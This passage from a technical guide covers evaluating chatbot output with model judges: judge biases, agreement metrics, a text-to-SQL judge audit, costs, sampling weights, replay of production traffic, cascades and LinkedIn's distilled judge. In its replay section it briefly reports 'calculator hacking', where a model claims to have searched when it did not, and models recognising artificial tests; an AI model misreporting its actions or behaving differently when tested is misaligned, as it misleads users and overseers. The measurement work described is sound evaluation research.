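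**Length.** Early judges tended to prefer longer answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict (below 0.011 for every judge). Lukassen and colleagues padded one answer in each pair and found that padding counted against an answer with 2026 judges, but in its favor with GPT-3.5 Turbo. When the better answer was padded, all five newer judges switched to the worse one in at least 5 cases in 100 beyond chance, the threshold for counting as biased. Both results can hold, because a judge can mark down filler without preferring short answers in general. Many users dislike filler too, so it is debatable how much of this is an error.

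Long responses are also harder to judge. Li and colleagues examined three judges that checked whether answers were grounded in source documents, and all three agreed less with people as the answers got longer. Long answers were more often only partly grounded, which is harder to recognise than an answer that is fully grounded or not grounded at all.

Emotional tone still affects judges' verdicts. Lukassen and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo rewrite answers to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, and this changed the 2026 judges' verdicts as much as the older judges'. The rewriting may also have made the answers less clear, which would justify some of the changes.

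**Preference for a model's own output.** *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) distinguishes self-preference, where a judge favours answers that the same model wrote, from family bias, where it favours answers from related models. For example, Claude Opus might favour an answer from Claude Sonnet over one from GPT. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) cites 2025 research on job applications that covered 2,245 profiles in 24 occupations. That research put the bias towards applications written by a model of the judge's own family at 67–82%, regardless of their quality, with the highest figure for GPT-4o. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) reports errors related to model family in a judge that uses Muse-Glimmer-30B, a recent open model.

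A judge model may favour responses from its own model family, so a company that uses the same family for its chatbot and its judge may report too high a pass rate. The bias does more damage when the company compares suppliers, because the judge could favour the chatbot from its own supplier even if users would not.

**Leniency.** Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had GPT-2, a very weak model from 2019, answer 100 questions three times each. Nine people and two small judge models scored the 300 answers from 0 to 100. On average, Llama 3 8B scored them 23 points higher than people did, and Qwen2.5 7B scored them 9.5 points higher. The gap may be smaller for a modern chatbot, whose better answers leave a lenient judge less room to overrate them. Li and colleagues found a similar fault in Gemini 2.0 Flash, which too often gave the top grade to long answers that the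 source documents did not support.

**Inconsistency between runs.** A judge can give different verdicts on the same response, even at temperature zero. When Lukassen and colleagues sent prompts about open-ended questions twice, the five 2026 judges repeated 91–98% of their verdicts. Norman and colleagues cite earlier research that found repeat rates as low as 70% at a temperature of 1.

A judge can score consistently and still disagree with people. Tiwari asked each judge to score every answer three times. Llama 3 8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of answers, and Qwen2.5 7B did so for 92.3%. But their scores had correlations of only 0.275 and 0.340, respectively, with the average human score, while the human raters had an average correlation of 0.967 with each other. Asking one judge repeatedly therefore reduces random variation but not systematic errors.

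**Answers the judge could not have produced.** A judge that cannot solve a maths problem has to go by how convincing the solution looks. Norman and colleagues tested their judges on JudgeBench, a set of 350 items, including maths and code, for which one answer is objectively better. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. On MT-Bench, which is based on the answers people prefer, the same judges ranged only from 0.38 to 0.51. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench but second to last on JudgeBench. A judge chosen for how well it matches people's preferences may therefore be unable to tell whether code works.

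The study switched off the hidden reasoning that some of these models normally do before answering, so those models might do better in practice. A reference answer or a tool that runs the code also helps with hard questions.

### Agreement with people, and what it hides

The claim that model judges agree with people as well as people agree with each other goes back to 2023. Zheng and colleagues introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, and reported that GPT-4 agreed with people in over 80% of comparisons. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) still cites this result as the starting point for research on judges. But the result comes from an old model choosing the better of two chatbot answers, so we can infer little from it about how well a current judge scores a company's live traffic.

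Even on MT-Bench, the percentage overstates how well judges agree with people. Norman and colleagues found that their 21 judges agreed with people 79–85% of the time, with kappas 34–41 points lower. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, which kappa corrects for, but chance can't explain all of it. If people and judges chose "first", "second" and "tie" equally often, 85% agreement would mean a kappa of about 0.78, well above the best judge's 0.51. Their percentages leave out comparisons that people called a tie, but the kappas probably include them, so much of the gap may come from ties that the judges missed.

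Agreement is even less informative when bad responses are rare. The table compares two judges on 1,000 responses, of which people consider 50 bad.

| | Judge that always says "pass" | Judge that catches some failures |
|---|---|---|
| Good responses it passes | 950 of 950 | 920 of 950 |
| Bad responses it fails | 0 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Agreement with people | 95% | 95% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.52 |

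The first judge is useless, but it agrees with people as often as the second does. Kappa distinguishes the two, but it also changes with the share of responses that are bad. The shoe-shop judge from the first section had a kappa of 0.68 when a fifth of the responses were bad. If only 1% were bad, the same judge would have a kappa of about 0.20. A team should therefore report the share of good responses passed and the share of bad ones failed, alongside any single figure. It also needs enough bad responses to measure the second share. A random sample of 200 from the traffic in the table would contain only about ten bad ones.

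These problems affect how much we can rely on published results. Chhabra and colleagues had two experts check 60 replies, and their judge agreed with the experts 84–91% of the time, depending on the criterion. Those are raw percentages from a small sample, so they don't show how many rare, serious failures the judge would catch.

Biskupski and Kleber avoided the shortage of bad examples by building eight sets with roughly equal numbers of good and bad ones. The sets covered subjects such as harmful advice, damage to a brand and factual accuracy, and had 34 to 113 examples each. They first tested the models on small subsets, then kept the best 12 models and three prompts for the full sets. GPT-4o did best, with an F1 score of 0.96 out of 1 when the prompt asked it to reason step by step. Several open models with at least 32 billion parameters also did well. Four models trained specifically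 to filter unsafe content, and one trained as a judge, did worse on average than an ordinary small model because they adapted poorly to new criteria.

An F1 score of 0.96 on balanced test sets does not carry over to live traffic. When nearly all responses are good, a judge that wrongly fails even a small share of them can produce more false failures than there are real ones.

### An audit of a judge in production

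Liu, Wu and Fang (2026), in *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline*, show how badly a judge can do before anyone measures its performance. Their software writes test questions about a telecom customer database and, for each one, a query in the database language SQL to answer it. GPT-4o mini judged whether each query answered its question faithfully, based on the question, the query, the database's structure and the first ten rows of the result. The audit began when analysts kept finding reasonable queries that the judge had rejected.

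Two of the researchers labelled 234 pairs of questions and queries, drawn mainly from those the judge had flagged. They considered 192 of the queries good and 42 bad. The judge wrongly flagged 148 of the good ones and missed 6 of the bad ones, so its agreement with the researchers was barely better than chance (a kappa of 0.04). On 200 random cases, its kappa was 0.42. The first sample makes the judge look worse than it is on typical cases, but it contained enough mistakes to find their cause.

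About two-thirds of the false alarms had the same cause. The valid grades in one database column were A, B, C, D, E and z, but the judge treated only A to D as valid. When E or z appeared in the result, it flagged the query for including invalid grades. The two-thirds estimate is uncertain. The researchers used GPT-4o mini, the model under audit, to classify the false alarms a second time, and it identified only 68% of the cases they had put in this group.

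They then tried new prompts and other models on the same 234 cases.

| Judge | Kappa | Good queries wrongly flagged | Bad queries missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, original prompt | 0.04 | 77% | 14% |
| GPT-4o mini, told to flag only clear violations | 0.23 | 7% | 74% |
| GPT-4o mini, told to think step by step | 0.32 | 4% | 71% |
| GPT-4o mini, without the result rows | 0.37 | 7% | 60% |
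| GPT-5.4 mini, original prompt | 0.63 | 5% | 36% |

Removing the rows that had misled the judge worked better than adding any instruction, so more context is not always better. But with every new prompt, the judge went from flagging too much to missing most bad queries. Replacing the model helped far more than changing the prompt. Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, reached a kappa of 0.72 overall and 0.94 on the random cases, while Claude Opus 4.7 reached 0.71 and 0.93. The sample was too small to show which was better, but Qwen cost about 10 cents per 1,000 questions and Opus about $30, so Liu and colleagues now use Qwen for routine work.

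A judge that performs well on one database may do worse on another. On a public set of finance questions with cryptic column names, Opus wrongly flagged 7.5% of good queries, up from 1.6%, and GPT-5.4 mini wrongly flagged 17%, up from 4.7%. But some of the disagreements there came from mistakes in the reference queries. The researchers found errors in 23 to 27 of the 106 that experts had written for the set, and Qwen had flagged 85% of the 27 they counted. A team that treats every human label as correct will count some of a judge's correct flags as mistakes.

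### Which remedies help

The simplest remedy for order bias is to ask for each comparison in both orders and average the two results. This removes the bias because each answer appears once in each position. Lukassen and colleagues tried this with decision models, a cheap kind of judge that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. It doubled the cost and changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 percentage points. Telling the judge to ignore the order is not enough, because all their prompts did so and every decision model was still biased. For a 2026 language model with little order bias, the second call may not be worth the cost.

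Asking a judge for its reasons before its verdict plausibly helps, because a language model writes from beginning to end, so reasons that come after a verdict can only defend it. In Biskupski and Kleber's tests, putting the verdict first made judges slightly worse on average, especially small ones. Prompts that asked for longer step-by-step reasoning mainly helped larger models, while most small models did better with simpler instructions. In the audit of the SQL judge, a step-by-step prompt reduced false alarms but made the judge miss far more bad queries. Judges do not always need to write reasons to be accurate. Lukassen and colleagues found that decision models were about as accurate as 2026 language models on unaltered pairs, at a thirty-seventh of the median cost. But a team that gives up the reasons loses a quick way to check the verdicts.

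Biskupski and Kleber showed six judge models their own first verdicts and asked them to correct any errors. Nearly every combination of model and prompt performed worse after this review, and small models declined the most.

Panels of different models can help if every member is competent. When Liu and colleagues required both GPT-4o mini and the better GPT-5.4 mini to flag a query, kappa fell from 0.63 to 0.57. When a flag from either model was enough, kappa fell to 0.07. The two models disagreed on 154 cases, and the better one was right in 142 of them, so the weaker one mostly added errors.

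The majority verdict of a panel of GPT-5.4 mini, Qwen and Opus reached a kappa of 0.73, slightly better than the 0.72 of Qwen alone. When the researchers accepted only unanimous verdicts and sent the other 10% of cases to people, kappa on the remaining cases rose to 0.79. Most of the gain therefore came from excluding the disputed cases. The researchers now use the panel this way for high-stakes work, at about $31 per 1,000 questions plus the cost of human review.

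Li and colleagues had ten judges assess whether answers were grounded, then measured how closely each method's ranking of the answers matched people's ranking (1 is a perfect match). A plain average of all ten judges' scores reached 0.58, below the best single judge at 0.63. A weighted average, with weights learned from human scores, reached 0.65. Their own method, which predicts which judges will be reliable for each response and uses only those, reached 0.68. It needs human scores for training, and what it learned carried over only partly to new subjects.

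A panel of language models cannot correct an error that all its members share. In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, some emotional rewrites changed the verdict of almost every model, and others changed almost none. When models react this similarly, a second or third opinion adds little.

A team can also correct a judge's output afterwards. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* presents a method for judges that give their confidence that the first of two answers is better. Suppose a judge's confidence averages 80% when the first answer is longer, but people prefer that answer only 65% of the time. The judge is 15 points overconfident on these comparisons. The method learns such gaps from human preferences and adjusts the confidence, which can reverse the verdict. It uses numerical representations of the answers to find groups of comparisons with similar errors, so it can correct biases nobody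 has identified.

In tests on five sets of human preferences, the method reduced errors related to order by a median of 64%, to length by 60% and to model family by 46%. The largest reductions from the alternatives, which included asking in both orders, were 36%, 22% and 31%. Accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points on average. Specifying which answer was longer reduced the length-related error by about another third.

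The method worked best on the largest sets, which contained more than 50,000 comparisons. Few companies have that many human labels for their own product, and on one of the smaller sets, two alternatives designed to address order bias beat the method. The researchers have tested it only on comparisons between two answers, so a team that gives pass/fail verdicts on single responses cannot yet rely on it.

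## Choosing what to score and making each score affordable

A company can afford to score every response if it chooses a cheap enough judge. Chhabra and colleagues estimate a cost of 1.4 cents per judgment, which comes to $14,000 a day for a million daily responses. Each judgment scores all eight of their criteria in one call. Separate calls could cost nearly eight times as much.

The estimate uses prices for GPT-4.1, an older model. The table shows what the same 3,000 input tokens and 400 output tokens cost on Claude models, according to Anthropic's *Pricing* page. The last column applies the half-price batch rate, which a company can use when it does not need the verdicts immediately.

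| Judge | One judgment | A million judgments | A million in batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4 cents | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2 cents | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1 cent | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.05 cents | $500 | $250 |

The rubric is the same in every call, so a company can also cache it and pay much less for it each time. Suppose the rubric and its examples take up 2,000 of the 3,000 input tokens. Sonnet charges a twentieth of the normal input price for cached text, so if the rubric is read from the cache in every call, the cost per response falls from 1 cent to 0.62 cents, or 0.31 cents in a batch. Output then makes up about two-thirds of the bill, so the company can save the most by asking the judge for shorter reasons. Without the discounts, a judge that writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 400 would cost 2.6 cents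 per response on Sonnet.

Even the cheapest judge is expensive at the largest scale. Scoring 3 billion responses a day in batches with Haiku would cost $750,000 a day.

### Which responses to score

A company that needs only an average can score a uniform random sample, where each response is equally likely to be chosen. Scoring 10,000 responses with Sonnet costs $100, and at a pass rate of 90%, the sampling margin of error is 0.6 percentage points. Scoring all million responses would remove only the sampling error.

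The company also has to decide what to sample. A uniform sample of responses gives the most weight to the people who send the most messages, while a sample of users counts everyone equally. Replies in the same conversation tend to succeed or fail together, so 1,000 replies from 300 conversations contain less information than 1,000 replies from 1,000 conversations. Chhabra and colleagues averaged their scores by conversation, which left them with 70 conversations to compare instead of 237 replies to short queries.

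Small groups need separate samples, a design called stratified sampling. Suppose 90% of a product's responses are in English, 9% in Spanish and 1% in Burmese, with pass rates of 92%, 90% and 60%. The company can afford 3,000 judgments.

| | Uniform sample | 1,000 from each language |
|---|---|---|
| Burmese responses scored | about 30 | 1,000 |
| Margin for the Burmese pass rate | ±17.5 points | ±3.0 points |
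| Margin for the overall pass rate | ±1.0 points | ±1.5 points |

The stratified sample measures Burmese far better and the overall rate slightly worse. To calculate the overall rate, the company must weight each language by its share of traffic: 0.90 × 92% + 0.09 × 90% + 0.01 × 60% = 91.5%. A plain average of the three rates would give 80.7%, because it would count Burmese as a third of traffic.

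The right groups depend on the decision. *SAGE* (Le, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how LinkedIn evaluates its search results. When engineers compare candidate models before a release, they usually oversample rare queries, such as those in foreign languages. When they run an A/B test, they divide the sample by channel, such as email and the jobs page, so that the busiest channel does not dominate the result.

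To find failures, a company can score a targeted sample of the responses most likely to be bad. Clues include a tool error, a user repeating the question, and a high score from a simple classifier. OpenAI's LASER system combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to choose conversations for safety evaluation.

### Why a targeted sample needs weights

Targeted samples contain many more failures than normal traffic, so their raw failure rate is far too high to use as an estimate for all traffic. Suppose a classifier marks 20,000 of a day's million responses as suspicious, and the company scores 5,000 of those and 5,000 of the rest.

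| | Suspicious | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Bad responses | 2,000 | 980 | 2,980 |
| Responses scored | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance of selection | 1 in 4 | 1 in 196 | |
| Bad responses found | 500 | 5 | 505 |
| Found × weight | 500 × 4 = 2,000 | 5 × 196 = 980 | 2,980 |

In the raw sample, 5.05% of responses are bad, 17 times the true rate of 0.298%. To correct this, the company counts each bad response it finds as 1 divided by its chance of selection. A suspicious response had a 1 in 4 chance, so it counts as four responses, while any other response counts as 196. The weighted total matches the true number of failures.

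The match is exact only because the example assumes the company found the average number of bad responses among the others, which is five. Finding two would have given an estimate of 2,392, and finding nine would have given 3,764. The 95% margin is about ±870, not much better than the ±1,070 of a uniform sample of the same size. The main benefit of targeting is that engineers get 505 failures to study, compared with about 30 from a uniform sample.

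Weighting cannot correct for responses that had no chance of selection. If the company scored only suspicious responses, it would miss the other 980 failures, a third of the total, and its data would not show that they exist. It also has to record each response's chance of selection when it draws the sample, because it may be unable to recalculate that chance if it later retrains the classifier.

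Without weights, failure rates on a set of difficult prompts can differ greatly from those in production. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, for example, are real requests that had previously led models to misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, compares results on this set with real traffic. GPT-5.4 gave hateful responses to 5.7% of the relevant prompts but in only 0.039% of its production turns, about 150 times less often. Results on the set can also move in the opposite direction from those in production. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the rate of help with violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on the set but fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000 turns in production. OpenAI cannot simply reweight these prompts, because it did not draw them with known probabilities.

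Failures can also be rare for a single request, since a model may answer the same request differently each time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues propose estimating the chance of a harmful answer with importance sampling, which makes harmful answers more likely during the test and then uses weights to correct for the change. This takes far fewer attempts than asking the original model repeatedly until it fails.

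### Scoring before or after the user sees the response

A judge can prevent harm only if it scores the response before the user sees it. A judge that writes 400 tokens at 100 tokens a second makes the user wait four more seconds. The product also can't show the answer as the chatbot writes it, and the company loses the batch discount. Anthropic sells a faster mode for Opus 5.5 at twice the normal price, so one judgment costs 4 cents, compared with 1 cent in a batch.

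The judge will also block some good answers. If a system produces a million answers a day, 99% of them are good, and the judge wrongly fails 2% of those, it blocks 19,800 good answers a day. How much this matters depends on what the user gets instead. A search engine can leave out one result and show the next, but a chatbot has to write a new answer, hand the conversation to a person or apologise.

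Scoring responses after they are sent is cheaper and gives the judge more evidence, such as the user's next message, but it can't prevent the first case of a problem.

Most products can combine scoring before delivery with scoring afterwards. The shoe shop could hold every refund until a judge has checked the trace, since a wrong refund costs money, and score its answers about shoe sizes overnight. It could also run a very small, fast judge on every response before delivery and a better one on a sample afterwards.

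### Replaying stored requests through a new model

A company can also score a new model's responses before any user sees them by giving the model real requests from the past. Three OpenAI researchers described evaluations based on production traffic in a December 2025 post, *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations*. Williams and colleagues refined the post's list of misbehaviours and tested how well such replays forecast what a model will do after release. Their method has four steps:

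1. Software removes identifying details from recent ChatGPT conversations and picks user messages from them uniformly at random.
2. It keeps each conversation up to the chosen message and deletes everything after it.
3. The new model writes the next response.
4. A judge checks the response for known misbehaviours, and an automated audit looks for new kinds.

After the release, the researchers run the same judges on real traffic and compare the results with the forecast. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series releases. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the production results, although the model was already public when they made the final version.

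Replay was good at forecasting large changes. When the rate of a disallowed kind of content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for Challenging Prompts. Most of replay's estimates were within a factor of two to five of the real rates. Replay had more trouble beating a forecast of no change. For GPT-5.4, it came closer than that forecast for 11 of the 20 misbehaviours but was no better on average, partly because many rates had barely moved.

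The largest error involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for the answer. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test environment and the live product. The researchers estimate that without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

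Such differences are hard to avoid when a model uses tools. A new model cannot repeat an old refund or edit a live database just for a test. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools' outputs, and tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They asked a judge to tell real sessions from simulated ones. At first, the judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator could also consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool outputs and read-only versions of online services.

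Replay also avoids a weakness of artificial tests, which models may recognise and respond to differently. When prompted to judge whether various records came from tests, GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of the records in each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones.

Old requests cannot show everything about a new model. These replays cover only a single response, so they miss how the user's next message would change if the new model gave a better answer. People may also start asking for things the old model could not do. Like any random sample, a replay can miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling riskier conversations more heavily and correcting for it afterwards, but leave this to future work.

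Outsiders who want to check a model do not have its production traffic. The companion post *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) discusses using public conversations instead. Williams and colleagues tried this with WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to its release. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent ChatGPT traffic.

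### Sending difficult cases to a better judge

In a cascade, a cheap judge scores every response and passes only some to a better judge. If Haiku scores a million responses for $500 and sends 10% of them to Opus for another $2,000, the total is $2,500, compared with $20,000 for Opus alone. If Haiku sends 80%, the total is $16,500, a saving of only $3,500.

The usual rule is to pass on a case when the cheap judge's confidence falls below a threshold. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2025), in *Trust or Escalate*, show how to set the threshold so that the verdicts agree with people at a chosen rate. The cheap judge first scores a calibration set that people have also judged. The researchers then look for the lowest threshold λ at which a statistical test still shows that the judge disagrees with people in no more than a share α of the cases above it. The resulting guarantee is

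P(judge agrees with people | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

and it holds with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where δ is the accepted risk that the calibration set was misleading.

For example, a company might want 90% agreement with 95% certainty. Suppose 300 calibration cases lie above a possible threshold and the judge disagrees with people on 20 of them, or 6.7%. If the true disagreement rate were 10%, 20 or fewer disagreements would occur only about 3% of the time, so the threshold is acceptable. But 25 or fewer would occur about 20% of the time, so the threshold would not be acceptable if the judge disagreed on 25 cases, or 8.3%.

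A judge's own statement of confidence is often unreliable, so in *Trust or Escalate*, Jung and colleagues have the judge imitate several annotators, each represented in the prompt by a few sample verdicts. The more the imitations agree, the higher the confidence. Each judge in the cascade has its own confidence threshold, and cases that even the last judge is unsure about get no verdict. On a set of chatbot comparisons where GPT-4 alone almost never reached 80% agreement with people, this method guaranteed more than 80% agreement while giving verdicts on almost 80% of the cases, even when it used cheap models such as Mistral-7B. People would have to judge the remaining fifth.

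When failures are rare, a judge that confidently passes everything can satisfy the guarantee, just as it can score well on raw agreement. A company therefore needs a separate requirement for bad responses. The calibration set also has to resemble current traffic. Finally, the method assumes that disagreement with people becomes less likely as the judge's confidence rises. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) points out that this is not always true and trains a separate model to estimate confidence.

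A cascade also misses every failure that the cheap judge confidently passes, which may happen because that judge doesn't have the trace or reads Burmese badly. Suppose 1,000 of a million responses are bad. The cheap judge confidently passes 900,000 responses, including 400 of the bad ones, and sends the other 100,000 to a better judge. The cascade can then catch at most 600 of the 1,000 bad responses, and if the better judge catches 90% of those 600, it catches 540.

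To find out what the cheap judge misses, the company can also send the better judge a random sample of the responses that the cheap judge confidently passed. In this example, only one in 2,250 of those responses is bad, so finding about ten failures would take 22,500 extra judgments, even if the better judge recognised every one. On Opus, this would cost $450, much less than the cascade saves.

Asking a cheap judge several times can work better than a cascade. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) tested both on RewardBench 2, where a judge scores four responses from 1 to 10 and has to give the best one the highest score. In the table, a cost of 1 is the price of asking GPT-5.4 once about each response.

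| Method | Correct | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, asked once | 71.7% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, with more GPT-5.4 calls where its scores varied | 74.9% | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, average of eight scores | 79.2% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, average of eight scores and a specific criterion | 81.5% | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, average of eight scores and a specific criterion | 85.8% | 1.3 |

The eight scores are cheap because OpenAI charges for the input only once when a request asks for several outputs. The cascade did badly because the variation in the small judge's scores was a poor sign of error. In a random pair of one correct and one incorrect judgment, the incorrect one would have more variable scores only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Jung and colleagues use a different measure of confidence and can leave difficult cases undecided, so their result does not contradict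 this one.

Repeated scoring may help less in live monitoring. The test counts ties as errors, and averaging eight scores breaks most ties. For the full GPT-5.4, accuracy rose by 9.8 points while the share of ties fell from 20.4% to 4.5%. A judge that gives pass/fail verdicts on single responses has no ties to break.

A company that repeats judgments should repeat them more often for responses whose scores vary more. In *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026) divide the calls in proportion to the variance of each response's scores. With 30 calls for three responses whose variances are 1, 1 and 4, the responses get 5, 5 and 20 calls. Because the variances are unknown at the start, the method first scores every response a few times, then updates its estimates as more scores arrive. It needed almost half as many calls as the closest practical alternatives to reach the same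 worst error on any single response. This helps when each score matters, but a company that wants an overall average usually learns more by using the next call on a new response.

### How LinkedIn built a small judge

A company can also train its own small judge. LinkedIn did this for its job and people searches, in a system that Le and colleagues call SAGE. The judge scores how well a search result matches a request such as "entry level data analyst", but the method would also work for scoring chatbot responses.

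LinkedIn's product owners began with a written policy that defines grades from 0 to 4. The judge scores attributes such as job title, seniority and location separately, and a fixed formula combines the scores, giving a match on responsibilities more weight than a match on company size. LinkedIn hides results graded 0 or 1 and mainly shows those graded 3 or 4. Ordinary code handles anything it can calculate exactly, such as how recent a job posting is.

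Experts on the product team then graded a few hundred examples, which serve as precedents for interpreting the policy. LinkedIn preferred this to a large set of labels from general annotators because a few experts can agree on difficult cases and revise the whole set within hours when the policy changes.

The first judge was o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. LinkedIn improved the judge's agreement with the precedents by investigating disagreements and correcting their causes, whether in the policy, the precedents or the judge. Le and colleagues measure agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, in which confusing a 3 with a 4 counts less than confusing a 0 with a 4. The table shows the results for people search.

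| Change | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Initial policy | 0.67 |
| Corrected human labels after the judge disagreed with them | 0.71 |
| Clarified the rules for people's names after annotators disagreed | 0.73 |
| Clarified the rules for industries after the judge invented information | 0.75 |
| Standardised the grades for profiles that do not belong to people | 0.77 |

The largest gain in agreement came from changing the human labels. Many of the changes were probably justified, since the judge often found evidence in long profiles and job postings that reviewers had overlooked, and experts confirmed each change. But the reviewers looked for mistakes where the judge disagreed with the labels, so they could easily miss cases where both were wrong. LinkedIn also measured agreement on the same precedents it was revising, so agreement on new cases may be lower than 0.77.

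The calibrated judge was too expensive for daily use. LinkedIn estimated that it cost more than half as much as the cheapest human labour, unqualified workers at the lowest rates on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The company therefore used distillation, training a small student model to reproduce a large teacher model's grades. The teacher graded a stratified sample of real searches, along with more conversational queries that LinkedIn wanted its search to handle. Engineers added examples of the rarer low grades so that the student would not rate nearly everything a good match. They then trained the student, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 312,000 graded examples.

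The first version for people search was poor, with a kappa of 0.54. Adding low grades, retraining all of the model's parameters instead of a small added set, and improving the teacher raised kappa above 0.7. The student's F1 score for recognising poor results rose from 0.61 to 0.85.

| Agreement (kappa) | Job search | People search |
|---|---|---|
| Between two experts | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Teacher and experts | 0.76 | 0.77 |
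| Student and experts | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Running the student costs 1/92 as much as running the teacher, so a daily bill of $14,000 would fall to about $150, plus the cost of training. LinkedIn accepted a drop of only 0.04 in kappa for this saving. Some companies can now save about as much without training their own model, because Haiku 5.5 costs 1/80 as much as Fable 5.2. They would still have to measure whether the cheaper model applies their rubric as well as a trained student would.

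With the student, LinkedIn can grade more than 100 million search results a week. Its engineers replay old searches through candidate models and discard the bad models before any user sees them. This reduced the time to choose a candidate from two weeks to three days. In one replay, a model found 16% fewer good results for searches about companies, and LinkedIn caught this before the release.

The student also grades a daily sample of live results. During one incident, the share of poor matches among the top ten results rose by 40% in a week. The closest measure of user behaviour, the ratio of jobs people dismissed to jobs they applied for, barely changed, so a company that watched only this ratio would probably have missed the problem.

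Even the student was too slow to check results while users waited, so LinkedIn distilled it again into a much smaller model. Engineers removed about 40% of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, shortened the documents it reads, and trained it to output a single-token grade without written reasoning. The smaller model handles more than 10,000 requests a second and agrees with the student at a kappa of 0.77. Le and colleagues do not report how well it agrees with people.

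LinkedIn tested this smallest model in two A/B tests of its job alert emails. Poor matches fell by 29% in the first and 51% in the second. But LinkedIn measured both drops with the student, which the smallest model had learned from, so a large improvement was likely. The number of daily users also rose, by 0.12% and 0.13%, which is better evidence that users benefited because it does not depend on the judge.

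### What a student inherits from its teacher

How2Judge, another distilled judge with 8 billion parameters, shows more precisely where a student's errors come from. Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) built it in *How2Everything* to check whether written instructions, such as a recipe, contain a mistake that would stop the reader from reaching the goal. GPT-5, the teacher, labelled 73,000 examples, which cost roughly $160 at the researchers' price of about $15 per 7,000 judgments. Having three people label 200 examples cost them $3,600.

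On these 200 examples, the student agreed with GPT-5 90.5% of the time but with the majority of the human annotators 80.5% of the time. GPT-5 agreed with the majority 83.0% of the time. Individual annotators agreed with the others 84.7–88.5% of the time.

Each verdict is either "failure" or "no failure", so we can calculate from these percentages how many errors the two judges share. If the human majority is right, GPT-5 made 34 errors and the student made 39, and their verdicts differed on 19 examples. The student must then have copied 27 of GPT-5's errors, avoided 7 and added 12 of its own, which means more than two-thirds of its errors came from its teacher.

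A company that compares a student only with its teacher will miss these shared errors. It would measure 90.5% agreement for How2Judge and might think the judge is wrong in about 10% of cases, although people disagree with it in almost 20%. More labels from the same teacher would mainly help the student copy that teacher more closely. In LinkedIn's case, part of the student's improvement came from a better teacher.

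A student could also inherit a preference for certain models. Chang and colleagues tested this by scoring responses from GPT, Gemini and Claude models with How2Judge and with one large judge from each of those families. All four judges ranked the models in the same order, but their scores differed. A student may therefore be good enough for choosing between two models even when its pass rates for both are wrong.

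Students are also harder to change. LinkedIn can give its teacher a revised policy in the prompt, but the student was trained on verdicts made under the old policy. After a substantial change, the teacher has to grade new examples and engineers have to retrain the student.

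## Correcting the scores with a small set of human labels

A company with a cheap judge can score every response, but scoring more responses does not remove the judge's errors. Suppose 90% of a product's responses are good, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 (it passes 90% of good responses) and a specificity of 0.7 (it fails 70% of bad ones). Out of a million responses, it passes 810,000 of the 900,000 good ones and 30,000 of the 100,000 bad ones, for a pass rate of 84%. The sampling margin of error is less than 0.1 percentage points, but the pass rate is six points too low.

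The judge also makes improvements look smaller. If the true pass rate rises from 90% to 94%, the judge's figure rises from 84% to 86.4%, so a gain of 4 points appears as 2.4. Both effects follow from one equation:

p = θ × Se + (1 − θ) × (1 − Sp)

Here θ is the true pass rate, p is the judge's pass rate, and Se and Sp are the judge's sensitivity and specificity. When θ rises by one point, p rises by Se + Sp − 1 points, or 0.6 points for this judge. The quantity Se + Sp − 1, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes good and bad responses equally often.

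This judge understates pass rates above 75% and overstates those below, because a worse product gives the judge more bad responses to pass by mistake. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) simulated a judge with the same error rates and calculated ordinary 95% confidence intervals from its raw scores on 1,000 responses. Except at a few pass rates, the intervals almost never contained the true value.

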